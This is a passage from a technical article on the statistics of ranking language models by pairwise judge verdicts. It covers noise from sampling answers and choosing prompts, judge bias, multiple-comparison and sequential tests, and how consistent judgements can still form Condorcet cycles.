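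Sampling extra answers to each prompt is most useful when the dataset cannot grow. Suppose that X's chance of beating Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Two thirds of the variance then comes from sampling the answers, by a calculation Miller makes for right and wrong answers. Judging two pairs of answers per prompt instead of one lowers the variance by a third, and judging four halves it. Doubling the number of prompts also halves it but requires only as many answers as judging two pairs per prompt, so new prompts are better if they are available.

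Wang measured these components for a very large number of model pairs and found that sampling answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. For example, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each give one answer per problem have to differ by about 8 points before the gap is significant, even in a problem-by-problem comparison. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to 2 to 4 points. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and preferences may behave differently.

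Miller advises against setting the models' temperature to zero to remove the variation in their answers, because this changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between answers into variation between questions. In one of his true-or-false examples, it triples the part of the variance that only more questions can reduce.

Another common mistake is to rerun the same prompts and report the spread of the results, which ignores the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, publishes error bars of this kind, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculates them to allow for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the agents. The new intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

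The judge's bias matters most in large datasets, where other errors have averaged out. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with five wordings of the instructions, and then computed ordinary 95 percent intervals from one judge and one wording. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average of the whole panel reasonably often. With 2,000, they did so only 78 percent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals around one judge's result.

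Changing the judge can shift a model's win rate by much more than the reported error bars. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) points out that on the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini-2.5 has a win rate of 79.0 ± 2 percent with one judge and 49.1 ± 2.5 percent with another, and falls from second place to eighth.

Averaging over several judges reduces noise. On a set of safety ratings, Messing projects that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running every call eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and remove only another 5 percent. But averaging does not remove a preference that all the judges share.

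Kargi and Salinas instead measure the judge's error directly, by comparing a model judge's ratings of known models with ratings from human votes. They then widen the error bars for a new model accordingly. Their ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent win rate. With plain win, tie or loss verdicts, the typical 90 percent interval had to be 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. That is too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard, but it probably reflects the real uncertainty better than plus or minus 2 percent.

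### Related prompts

The formulas for the standard error and the sign test also require independent prompts, and evaluators can easily violate this requirement by accident. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge compares C with A on 100 prompts, in both orders, and returns 120 verdicts for C and 80 for A. A sign test on all 200 verdicts gives a p-value of about 0.006, instead of the 0.057 from one verdict per prompt. The second verdict on each prompt adds no information about the models, so the evaluator should combine the two before testing.

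Near-duplicate prompts also make a lead look more certain than it is. If the 100 prompts were really 50 pairs of paraphrases, and both members of a pair always got the same verdict, C's lead would amount to 30 to 20, with a p-value of 0.20. Real datasets contain many groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. Miller calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that it tripled when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage instead of treating them all as independent.

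The correction treats each group as a unit. It subtracts the average verdict from every verdict, adds up these deviations within each group, squares each group's total and sums the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of prompts, is the clustered standard error of the average verdict. Half of that is the standard error of the win rate. When every prompt is its own group, this reduces to the ordinary formula.

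In the worked example, all prompts of one kind get the same verdict. This is not a problem if the 100 prompts are a random sample of what users ask. But if someone picked three topics and wrote 40, 35 and 25 prompts on them, the dataset contains only three independent groups, and no test can show from three groups which model would win on a fourth topic.

### Testing many pairs

Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still produce nine or ten false leads on average. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false lead to 5 percent. For m pairs, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

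For A, B and C the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the leads of A over B and B over C remain significant. With 190 pairs, the first threshold is 0.00026. If each pair is compared on 100 prompts, the most lopsided result in the table would have to be at least 69 to 31 for any lead to remain significant after the correction.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied the correction to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were significant before correcting for all 36 pairs but not after, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and a more sensitive test that compared the models question by question might have confirmed some of these gaps.

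Choosing the best of many attempts creates the same problem, and readers cannot see it if the other attempts are unpublished. Messing discusses a case in which Chatbot Arena tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before its launch and only the best result became public. The best of 27 equally good variants should score about two standard errors above its true level. On 100 prompts, a true win rate of 50 percent would then appear to be about 60 percent.

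### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Evaluators often look at the results as they come in and stop once one model is clearly ahead. With an ordinary test, each look is another chance to mistake noise for a real lead. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times during the evaluation. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of runs.

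Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use a test that permits any number of looks. It works like a pair of running bets. In its simplest form, with an error rate α of 0.05, it goes as follows:

1. Two imaginary gamblers start with one dollar each. One always bets on X and the other always bets on Y. The first gambler's money measures the evidence against the hypothesis that X wins at most half the time, and the second gambler's money measures the evidence against the hypothesis that X wins at least half the time.
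2. The evaluator draws a random prompt and gets a verdict. The gambler who was right multiplies their money by 2ν, and the other multiplies theirs by 2(1 − ν). Here ν is a guess, from earlier verdicts, at how often the better model wins. If ν is 0.6, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. A tie changes nothing.
3. The test stops as soon as either gambler has 1/α dollars, here 20, and declares that gambler's model the winner.

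If X is not the better model, every bet on X is fair or unfavourable, so the expected fortune of X's gambler never rises above one dollar. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The test wrongly declares X better only if X's gambler reaches 20 dollars, so the probability of that error is at most 5 percent, however often anyone looks at the results and whenever the test stops.

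With ν fixed at 0.6, the bets on B against C and on A against B both pass 20 dollars within the 100 prompts. The bet on C against A ends at 7.50 dollars, so the test finds no winner between them unless a lucky run takes the bet past 20 dollars earlier. The prompts must be in random order, because if the dataset lists them by kind, A beats C on each of the first 40, and the gambler betting on A reaches 20 dollars after 17 prompts.

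The expected cost follows from how fast the money grows. If the better model's true win rate is p, the logarithm of its gambler's money rises on average by p ln(2ν) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − ν)) per verdict. The best choice is ν = p, which gives

D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

This quantity, D, is the divergence of the win rate from a fair coin, and it measures how quickly the two can be told apart. The money has to grow from 1 to 1/α, so the test needs roughly ln(1/α)/D judgements. With α = 0.05, a 60 percent win rate requires 3.00/0.0201, or about 150 judgements, and a 52 percent win rate requires 3.00/0.00080, or about 3,700.

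| True win rate | Fixed sample, 80% power | Betting test, stop at 1/α | Betting test, stop at 2/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 150 | 180 |
| 55% | 780 | 600 | 740 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,700 | 4,600 |

The last column matters because the models may be exactly tied. In that case, either gambler might reach 20 dollars by luck, and the chance of falsely declaring a winner can approach 10 percent. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that a threshold of 2/α brings this back to 5 percent, the same limit as for a two-sided sign test. At that threshold, the average saving is small. The figures also leave out the extra data needed to learn ν, and some runs take much longer than the average.

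The main advantage of a sequential test is that nobody has to guess the size of the lead beforehand. The test stops early if the lead is large, and otherwise continues until there is enough evidence or the prompts run out.

The full method also chooses prompts that are likely to separate the two models, and corrects the bets for this choice. When a language model predicted which prompts would be informative, the method needed fewer judgements than random selection in 57 to 59 percent of trials on three collections of preference data, which is only a modest improvement. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues then use the test as part of a procedure for sorting many models.

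### Leaving a pair undecided

At a 52 percent win rate, a dataset of 805 prompts will usually run out before either gambler reaches 20 dollars. The evaluator can then decline to rank the two models, which is different from calling them equal. Showing that a win rate is within two points of one half takes about 2,400 prompts, even if the verdicts split exactly evenly.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a leaderboard on this principle. Its method draws an arrow from one model to another only when a sequential test, corrected for all the pairs, supports the lead, and leaves the other pairs unresolved. The paper tests ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs together, always because of the same three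 closely matched models. After two runs, the method had drawn arrows for 41 of the 45 pairs. An evaluator can also set a minimum margin, so that the method draws arrows only for leads large enough to matter.

The result is usually a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Suppose W has a proven lead over X, Y and Z, and X and Y each have a proven lead over Z, but neither X nor Y has a proven lead over the other. Then W is first, Z is last, and X and Y could each be second or third. Khosravi and Huo calculate a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of models proven better than it, and its worst as the total number of models minus the number proven worse.

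Chatbot Arena's leaderboard shows ranges of this kind. In an explanation of its ranking method, LMArena calls them rank spreads and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models could all be first. The site used to show only the best rank in each range, which favored models with few votes because their error bars were wide.

Partial orders need extra care when they are based on win rates. Gao and colleagues compare average scores, so proving that W leads X and X leads Z also proves that W leads Z. This inference is not valid for win rates. In the worked example, the tests support A over B and B over C but leave A and C undecided. Combining these two results would put A above C, although C beat A on 60 of the 100 prompts.

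*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sequential method for votes on many pairs that limits the chance of ever making a false claim. According to Khosravi and Huo, the method uses transitivity to infer further comparisons from those it has proven, which is safe only if the true preferences contain no cycle. For A, B and C, an evaluator should report two comparisons as proven and the third as undecided. This result is not a partial order, because a partial order must be transitive.

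## How sound judgements can still form a cycle

In the worked example, the judge makes no mistakes, and the answers to every prompt can be ordered from best to worst: A, B, C on 40 prompts, B, C, A on 35 and C, A, B on 25. The three models still form a cycle because each result comes from a different majority of the prompts. On any prompt where A's answer is better than B's and B's is better than C's, A's is also better than C's. But only 40 prompts meet both conditions, and C's answer is better than A's on the other 60.

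The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the smallest example. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In a pairwise ranking of models, the prompts take the place of the voters.

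Performance metrics can also take the place of voters. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such a cycle among three language models on the formal logic questions of MMLU. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. So on two of the three metrics in each case, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

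A cycle can also arise on a single prompt. If a judge always prefers the answer that is better on at least two of three criteria, it can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though it applies the criteria correctly every time.

Some methods treat cycles as errors to remove. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, generate variants of each prompt and filter out patterns of contradictory verdicts before ranking the models. This is a reasonable way to handle a judge that contradicts itself. In the worked example, however, the verdicts on each prompt are consistent, so filtering could break the cycle only by discarding correct verdicts.

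### The exact condition for a cycle

Let p be the share of prompts with the order A, B, C, let q be the share with B, C, A, and let r be the share with C, A, B. The three shares add up to 1, and each model loses to the next on only one kind of prompt:

- A beats B when p + r > 1/2, which means q < 1/2.
- B beats C when p + q > 1/2, which means r < 1/2.
- C beats A when q + r > 1/2, which means p < 1/2.

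A cycle therefore exists exactly when every kind makes up less than half the dataset. The shares in the example are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so all three conditions hold. If one kind made up more than half, its order would be the overall ranking. If it made up exactly half, two of the models would tie.

Real datasets usually contain all six possible orders. An order and its reverse, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, cancel out in every comparison, so only the surplus of one over the other matters. Let a be the number of prompts with order A, B, C minus the number with C, B, A. Let b be the number with B, C, A minus the number with A, C, B, and let c be the number with C, A, B minus the number with B, A, C. Then:

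- A leads B by a + c − b prompts.
- B leads C by a + b − c prompts.
- C leads A by b + c − a prompts.

The cycle exists when all three leads are positive, which happens when each surplus is smaller than the other two combined. (If all three leads are negative, the cycle runs the other way.) Suppose we add 20 prompts with the order C, B, A to the example. The surplus a falls from 40 to 20, but the cycle remains because the largest surplus, now 35, is less than 20 + 25. If we added 30 instead, A and B would tie.

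Consistent verdicts also limit how strong a cycle can be. On any one prompt, at most two of the three wins in a three-model cycle can occur, so the three win rates can add up to at most 200 percent, and the lowest can be at most two thirds. The win rates in the worked example, 65, 75 and 60 percent, add up to exactly 200 percent. If the win rates on a set of stored answers add up to more than that, the judge's verdicts must be inconsistent on some of the prompts.

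### Non-transitive dice

A cycle can arise even on a single prompt with a perfect judge if the models write a new answer for each comparison. The best-known illustration is a set of four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. Each die stands for a model, and each face for the quality of an answer that model might give.

| Die | Faces | Beats | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | Q | 4/6 = 2/3 |
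| Q | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | R | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| R | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | S | 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 |
| S | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | P | 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3 |

For example, R shows a 6 on a third of its rolls, and a 6 always beats S. On the other two thirds R shows a 2, which wins only if S shows a 1, as S does on half of its rolls.

This is Condorcet's paradox again. Rolling all four dice together has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 equally likely outcomes, and each outcome ranks the dice from highest to lowest, as a voter would rank candidates. Each die in the cycle beats the next in two thirds of the outcomes. Sampling more answers from the models would not remove such a cycle, because it would only measure the same probabilities more precisely.

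Independent rolls limit how strong a cycle of three can be. When three models are judged on the same prompts, each can beat the next on two thirds of them. With three independent dice, even weighted ones, the lowest of the three win probabilities can be at most about 61.8 percent.

Cycles among dice also seem to need narrow conditions. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) discusses dice with a large number n of faces, each a random whole number from 1 to n. The Polymath project, an open collaboration of mathematicians, proved that if all the dice have the same average face, about a quarter of trios form a cycle. When the averages differ by more than a little, the die with the higher average almost always wins. Hazła and colleagues showed that if the faces come from almost any other continuous distribution, cycles become very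 rare even among dice with equal averages. So fresh sampling alone is probably a less common cause of cycles than differences between prompts, although real models are not random dice.

### McGarvey's theorem

Cycles can also include more than three models. In 1953, David McGarvey proved that any pattern of pairwise wins can arise from a collection of consistent rankings. So for any number of models and any choice of winner for each pair, there is a set of prompts that produces exactly those winners, even though the models have a clear order from best to worst on every prompt.

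The construction uses two prompts for each pair. If X is supposed to beat Y, they are:

1. a prompt with the order X, Y, followed by all the other models in any order;
2. a prompt with the other models first, in the reverse of that order, followed by X, Y.

X is better than Y on both prompts, while the results for every other pair cancel out. Repeating this for all pairs gives each intended winner a lead of exactly two prompts. For the cycle of A, B and C, the construction gives two prompts with each of the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which is Condorcet's example doubled.

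For m models, this takes m(m − 1) prompts, or 380 for 20 models, but fewer are enough. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns with reducing the number to m + 2 in 1959, or 22 prompts for 20 models. Very small datasets can't always produce every pattern of wins. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that five rankings can produce every pattern among 12 alternatives, but not every pattern among 22. Most benchmarks have far more prompts than any pattern requires, and larger datasets can still produce every pattern because adding two prompts with opposite orders changes no lead.

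McGarvey's theorem concerns only which model wins each pairing, and the leads in his construction are tiny. With 20 models, each winner leads by 191 prompts to 189. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes an extension by Debord that also lets us choose the size of every lead, provided that the leads are all even or all odd numbers of prompts. Large leads may require many extra prompts, however, so the win rates in a cycle of three still cannot add up to more than 200 percent.

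### Conditions that exclude cycles

The theorem shows that cycles can occur, but not how likely they are. They are impossible if the models differ in a sufficiently simple way, and several conditions guarantee this.

No cycle can occur if the quality of an answer is the model's strength, a single number, plus random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every model. The difference between two such noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the stronger of two models wins more than half the time. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) makes this argument. The Bradley-Terry model has this form, but Efron's dice do not, because some dice vary much more than others.

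When the answers are independent, a weaker condition also rules out cycles. For any two models, the higher-ranked one must be at least as likely as the other to exceed any given level of quality. *When is population mean rank a thing?*, an article about statistical tests based on ranks, points out that this is still a strong assumption, because two normal (bell-shaped) distributions satisfy it only if they have the same spread. A model that gives brilliant answers more often than its rival, but also useless ones more often, would violate it.

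Giving each model a single strength is plausible for a narrow dataset, such as one containing only similar arithmetic problems, but implausible when the models have different specialities. In the worked example, A is far better than C on some prompts and slightly worse on the rest, so no single gap in strength describes both groups of prompts.

Cycles are also impossible if the models differ along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. For example, the models might range from the briefest answers to the most detailed. Each prompt has an ideal level of detail, and answers get worse the further they are from it in either direction. Among any three models, the middle one can then never be the worst.

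This excludes a cycle, because a cycle would require X to beat the middle model and Z to beat X. Any two majorities share at least one prompt. On that prompt, Z is better than X and X is better than the middle model, so the middle model is the worst of the three, which contradicts the assumption. In the worked example, each model is the worst on one kind of prompt, so the three cannot be arranged on a line.

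This condition could be realistic for several versions of one model that differ mainly in length or caution. It does not suit models with different specialities, such as law, programming and poetry, because these have no natural order. Adding a second dimension does not rule out cycles. Elkind and colleagues show that any collection of rankings of three alternatives, including one that forms a cycle, fits a two-dimensional version of the condition.

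They also describe a more general condition, due to Amartya Sen. A trio cannot form a cycle if one of its models is never the best, never in the middle, or never the worst. A cycle needs prompts with each of the three orders A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B (or all three of their reverses), and Sen's condition excludes at least one order from each group. A specialist can meet this condition. For example, a programming model that gives the best answer to every programming prompt and the worst to everything else is never in the middle. It has the same win rate against both rivals, so it beats both, loses to both or ties with both. Three models that specialise in different subjects, each with a different second-best subject, can still form a cycle.

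A model that wins more than half its comparisons against each rival cannot be part of a cycle, although the models below it can still form one. For example, *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four language models, using 45 scoring policies in place of voters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three, and there were no cycles. One model may well beat all the others when it is much newer or larger, but this is less likely among the leading models, which often have different strengths.

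These conditions are sufficient to prevent cycles but not necessary, and cycles occur much less often than the conditions fail. Gordienko and colleagues tested many sets of three to five models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, again using metrics as voters. The table gives their results for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
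| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The majority order was always transitive when the metrics measured nearly the same thing, but it was intransitive in about a fifth of cases when they measured different things. A dataset with many different kinds of prompt may likewise be more prone to cycles than a narrow one. However, three metrics are a poor substitute for hundreds of prompts, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common such cycles are.

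### How often equally good models form a cycle

Suppose three models are equally good and chance alone decides each comparison. If each pair is compared on a different set of prompts, the three results are like independent coin tosses. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, one in each direction, so the probability of a cycle is one quarter. Chatbot Arena's votes, each on a different prompt, come close to this case.

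On a fixed dataset, all three pairs share the same prompts. If the six possible orders are equally likely on each prompt and the dataset is large, the probability falls to about 8.8 percent. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives this figure, and the argument goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, ask whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A. Record +1 for yes and −1 for no. A consistent order never gives the same answer to all three questions, which leaves six combinations. Any two of the questions have the same answer in two of these combinations and different answers in four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.
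2. Adding up the answers over all prompts gives three leads: A over B, B over C and C over A. Any two leads also have a correlation of −1/3. With many prompts, the leads follow a normal distribution, and the probability that two of them have the same sign is s = 1/2 − arcsin(1/3)/π, or about 0.392.
3. The models form a cycle when all three leads have the same sign. In that case, all three pairs of leads match. Otherwise exactly one pair matches. The average number of matching pairs is therefore 1 + 2 × (probability of a cycle), and it also equals 3s.

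Solving for the probability of a cycle gives

(3s − 1)/2 = 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

If the three results were independent, s would be 1/2 and the same formula would give one quarter. The difference arises because the ranking on each prompt is consistent, so if A is better than B and B is better than C on a prompt, A is also better than C on it. When chance gives A a lead over B and B a lead over C, A is therefore more likely to lead C on the same prompts. If each pair were compared on separate prompts, the third result would be independent of the other two.

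Random errors by the judge weaken this connection. If each verdict is independently wrong 10 percent of the time, the correlation shrinks from −0.33 to −0.21 and the probability of a cycle rises to about 15 percent. Close results have a similar effect even when the judge is perfect. Hazła and colleagues proved that if all three leads are very small compared with the square root of the number of prompts, the probability of a cycle returns to about one quarter. When the leads are this small, the correlation between them has almost no influence on their signs.

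A clear winner becomes less likely as the number of models grows. Hazła and colleagues report that, when all orders are equally likely, the probability that one model beats every other is 91.2 percent for three models, 51.1 percent for ten and 25.5 percent for 27.

On a shared dataset, the probability of a cycle can exceed 8.8 percent, because that figure assumes that all six orders are equally common. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that other distributions make an overall winner much less likely. Suppose the models rank A, B, C on a third of all possible prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. The models are still equally good in the sense that each is best, second and worst equally often. But A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts, so the probability of a cycle approaches 100 percent as the dataset grows.

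## Measuring cycles and testing them against noise

Chance alone often produces a cycle among models of similar quality, so finding one in a win matrix is weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic. An evaluator can count the cycles, measure how much of the win matrix they account for, and then test whether noise could have produced them.

### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is a cycle of three models. In a round robin without ties, every longer cycle contains a circular triad, so if there are no circular triads, there are no cycles. For example, suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a circular triad, and if W beats Y, then W, Y and Z do.

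Kendall and Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count the triads from the number of wins alone. With n models, of which model i beats sᵢ others, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of ways to choose three models. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one model beats both others, and in a circular triad none does. Model i beats both others in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triads, so the sum counts the triads without a cycle. Subtracting it from the first term gives the number of circular triads.

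Their coefficient of consistency compares T with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

Suppose V beats four other models, W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. The win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Five models form ten triads. A model with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, and these counts sum to 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so the remaining two triads are circular. Five models can have at most 5 × 24/24 = 5 circular triads, so the coefficient of consistence is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

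If independent coin tosses decided every pair, a quarter of the ten triads would be circular on average, or 2.5. Two is close to that average, and coin tosses produce two or fewer circular triads 47 percent of the time. They produce none 12 percent of the time, so with only five models even a perfect coefficient is weak evidence of a real order. But coin tosses are the wrong comparison when a consistent judge compares the models on a shared dataset. In that case, equally good models form a cycle in about 8.8 percent of triads, or 0.9 out of ten, so two is more than chance would usually produce.

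The coefficient is also a poor measure of how many results would have to be reversed to give an order. In the example, both circular triads disappear if W beats Z instead of losing. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) points out that one reversed result can create a single cycle or a great many. If 20 models have a perfect order except that the third-ranked model beats the first, there is one circular triad and the coefficient is 0.997. If the last-ranked model beats the first instead, there are 18 and the coefficient is 0.945.

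*Can LLMs Rank?* applies the coefficient to three small LLM judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges compared homeless households by their likely need for further help, and emergency patients by urgency. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. With many items, the largest possible share of circular triads is close to a quarter, so about 2 to 5 percent of the triads were circular.

A judge can have a high coefficient and still be unreliable. One that used a new random order for each run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless. The study therefore also compared the rankings from two runs. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest coefficient on three of the four collections, yet its two rankings agreed more closely than the other judges' on all four. On two collections, though, its lead was only about 0.001 in Kendall's tau.

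The study also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of people grew. In its simulations with the Bradley-Terry model, the share fell towards zero, so the study concludes that the judges' errors do not follow that model. This inference is weak because the smaller groups were random samples from the larger ones, so their expected share of circular triads was the same however the judges made their errors. The simulations instead added items that extended the range of quality, which made most comparisons easy. Because random sampling preserves the expected share, a round robin among 30 randomly chosen items gives an unbiased estimate of the share for the whole collection.

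### Separating scores from cycles

Like the sign ordering, a count of triads ignores the size of each lead. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method that uses the leads. It splits them into a part that a single score for each model can explain and a part that runs in circles. For a complete win matrix with the same number of prompts for each pair, the Hodge decomposition takes three steps:

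1. Subtract one half from each win rate to get the margin. If A's margin over B is 0.15, B's margin over A is −0.15.
2. Give each model a score equal to the sum of its margins divided by the number of models. The differences between these scores come as close to the margins as any scores can, as measured by the sum of the squared errors.
3. Subtract the difference in scores from each margin. The remainder is the cyclic part.

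In the worked example, the scores are 0.017 for A, 0.033 for B and −0.050 for C.

| Link | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.150 | −0.017 | 0.167 |
| B over C | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 |

With three models, the cyclic part is the same on every link and equals a third of the sum of the margins around the cycle, here 0.50/3 = 1/6. The squared margins add up to 0.0950 and the squared cyclic parts to 3 × (1/6)² = 0.0833, so the cyclic part accounts for about 88 percent of the total. The scores account for the other 12 percent or so, and the margins they imply have the wrong sign on two of the three links.

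The cyclic part's share of the squared margins is more informative than its size. When the verdicts on each prompt are consistent, the three win rates in a cycle add up to at most 200 percent, so the cyclic part cannot exceed 1/6. A perfect order, in which A beats B and C on every prompt and B beats C on every prompt, also has a cyclic part of 1/6, because the margin of A over C cannot exceed one half. But in a perfect order the cyclic part accounts for only 11 percent of the squared margins.

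The cyclic share can be large even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, where X, Y and Z had win rates of 70, 80 and 60 percent, it is 38 percent.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) instead applies the decomposition to log-odds, the logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate. On this scale, win rates that follow the Bradley-Terry model have no cyclic part. For example, if X beats Y and Y beats Z 75 percent of the time each, the model predicts that X beats Z 90 percent of the time. The plain margins then have a small cyclic part of 0.033, while the log-odds have none. Log-odds are therefore better for checking whether the Bradley-Terry model fits, but they are infinite if one model wins every comparison with another. The choice matters little for A, B and C, whose cyclic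 share is 86 percent with log-odds.

If some pairs have no comparisons, the decomposition has a third part, the harmonic part, for cycles that triads cannot account for. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, but nobody has compared W with Y or X with Z. The four models form a cycle, but no three of them have all been compared with one another. Okahara and colleagues note that the harmonic part is always zero when every pair has been compared.

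Noise also contributes to the cyclic part, and its contribution grows with the number of models. If n equally good models are compared independently, with the same number of comparisons for each pair, the average cyclic share is (n − 2)/n. That is a third for three models and 90 percent for 20, so a share of 90 percent among 20 closely matched models may come from noise alone.

### Testing a single cycle

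A cycle is real only if the true win rate in every link is above one half. Establishing a cycle at the 5 percent level therefore requires every link to pass a test at that level, so the largest p-value among the links must be below 0.05. Testing three links in this way needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a false cycle can pass only if a false link does.

In the worked example, the weakest link in the cycle is C's win over A. Its two-sided p-value is 0.057, so the cycle narrowly fails the test. Someone who had predicted this particular cycle in advance could use a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of 0.028. Redrawing the 100 prompts at random, with all three verdicts on each prompt kept together, reproduces the cycle about 97 percent of the time. The cycle may well be real, but the evaluator needs more prompts to establish it by the usual standard.

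Without a test, an evaluator can easily mistake a ranking of closely matched models for a cycle. Suppose model X's true win rate is 52 percent against Y and 54 percent against Z, and Y's is 52 percent against Z. The true order is X, Y, Z, and the win rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. The evaluator compares each pair on a separate set of 100 prompts and breaks any 50-50 tie with a coin toss.

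X comes out ahead of Y about 66 percent of the time, Y ahead of Z equally often, and Z ahead of X about 21 percent of the time. All three happen together 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.21, or about 9 percent, of the time. The opposite cycle, with Y ahead of X, Z ahead of Y and X ahead of Z, has a chance of 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.79, also about 9 percent. So a cycle appears about 18 percent of the time even though none exists. If an even split counts as a tie instead, the figure is about 14 percent.

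If every link must pass the test, a false cycle would appear only about once in 100,000 attempts with these win rates. But the test also misses many real cycles. If the true win rates were those in the worked example, just one link, C's win over A, would fail the test more than half the time with 100 prompts.

With many models, the evaluator also has many cycles to choose from. Twenty models form 1,140 triads, and someone who picks the most convincing cycle after seeing the results has in effect tested all of them. A simple remedy is to apply Holm's correction to all 190 pairs and look for cycles only among the leads that pass. This keeps the chance of any false lead to at most 5 percent, and the same limit applies to false cycles because each contains at least one false lead.

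### Testing whether a single ordering fits

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ordering plus random noise could explain a whole win matrix, rather than just one cycle. Seven openly available language models made four kinds of choice: which of two jokes is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each kind had 50 items. The models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, several times each.

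The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever each item has a fixed strength plus independent noise with the same distribution for all items. It works as follows:

1. Order the items by their average win rate against all the others.
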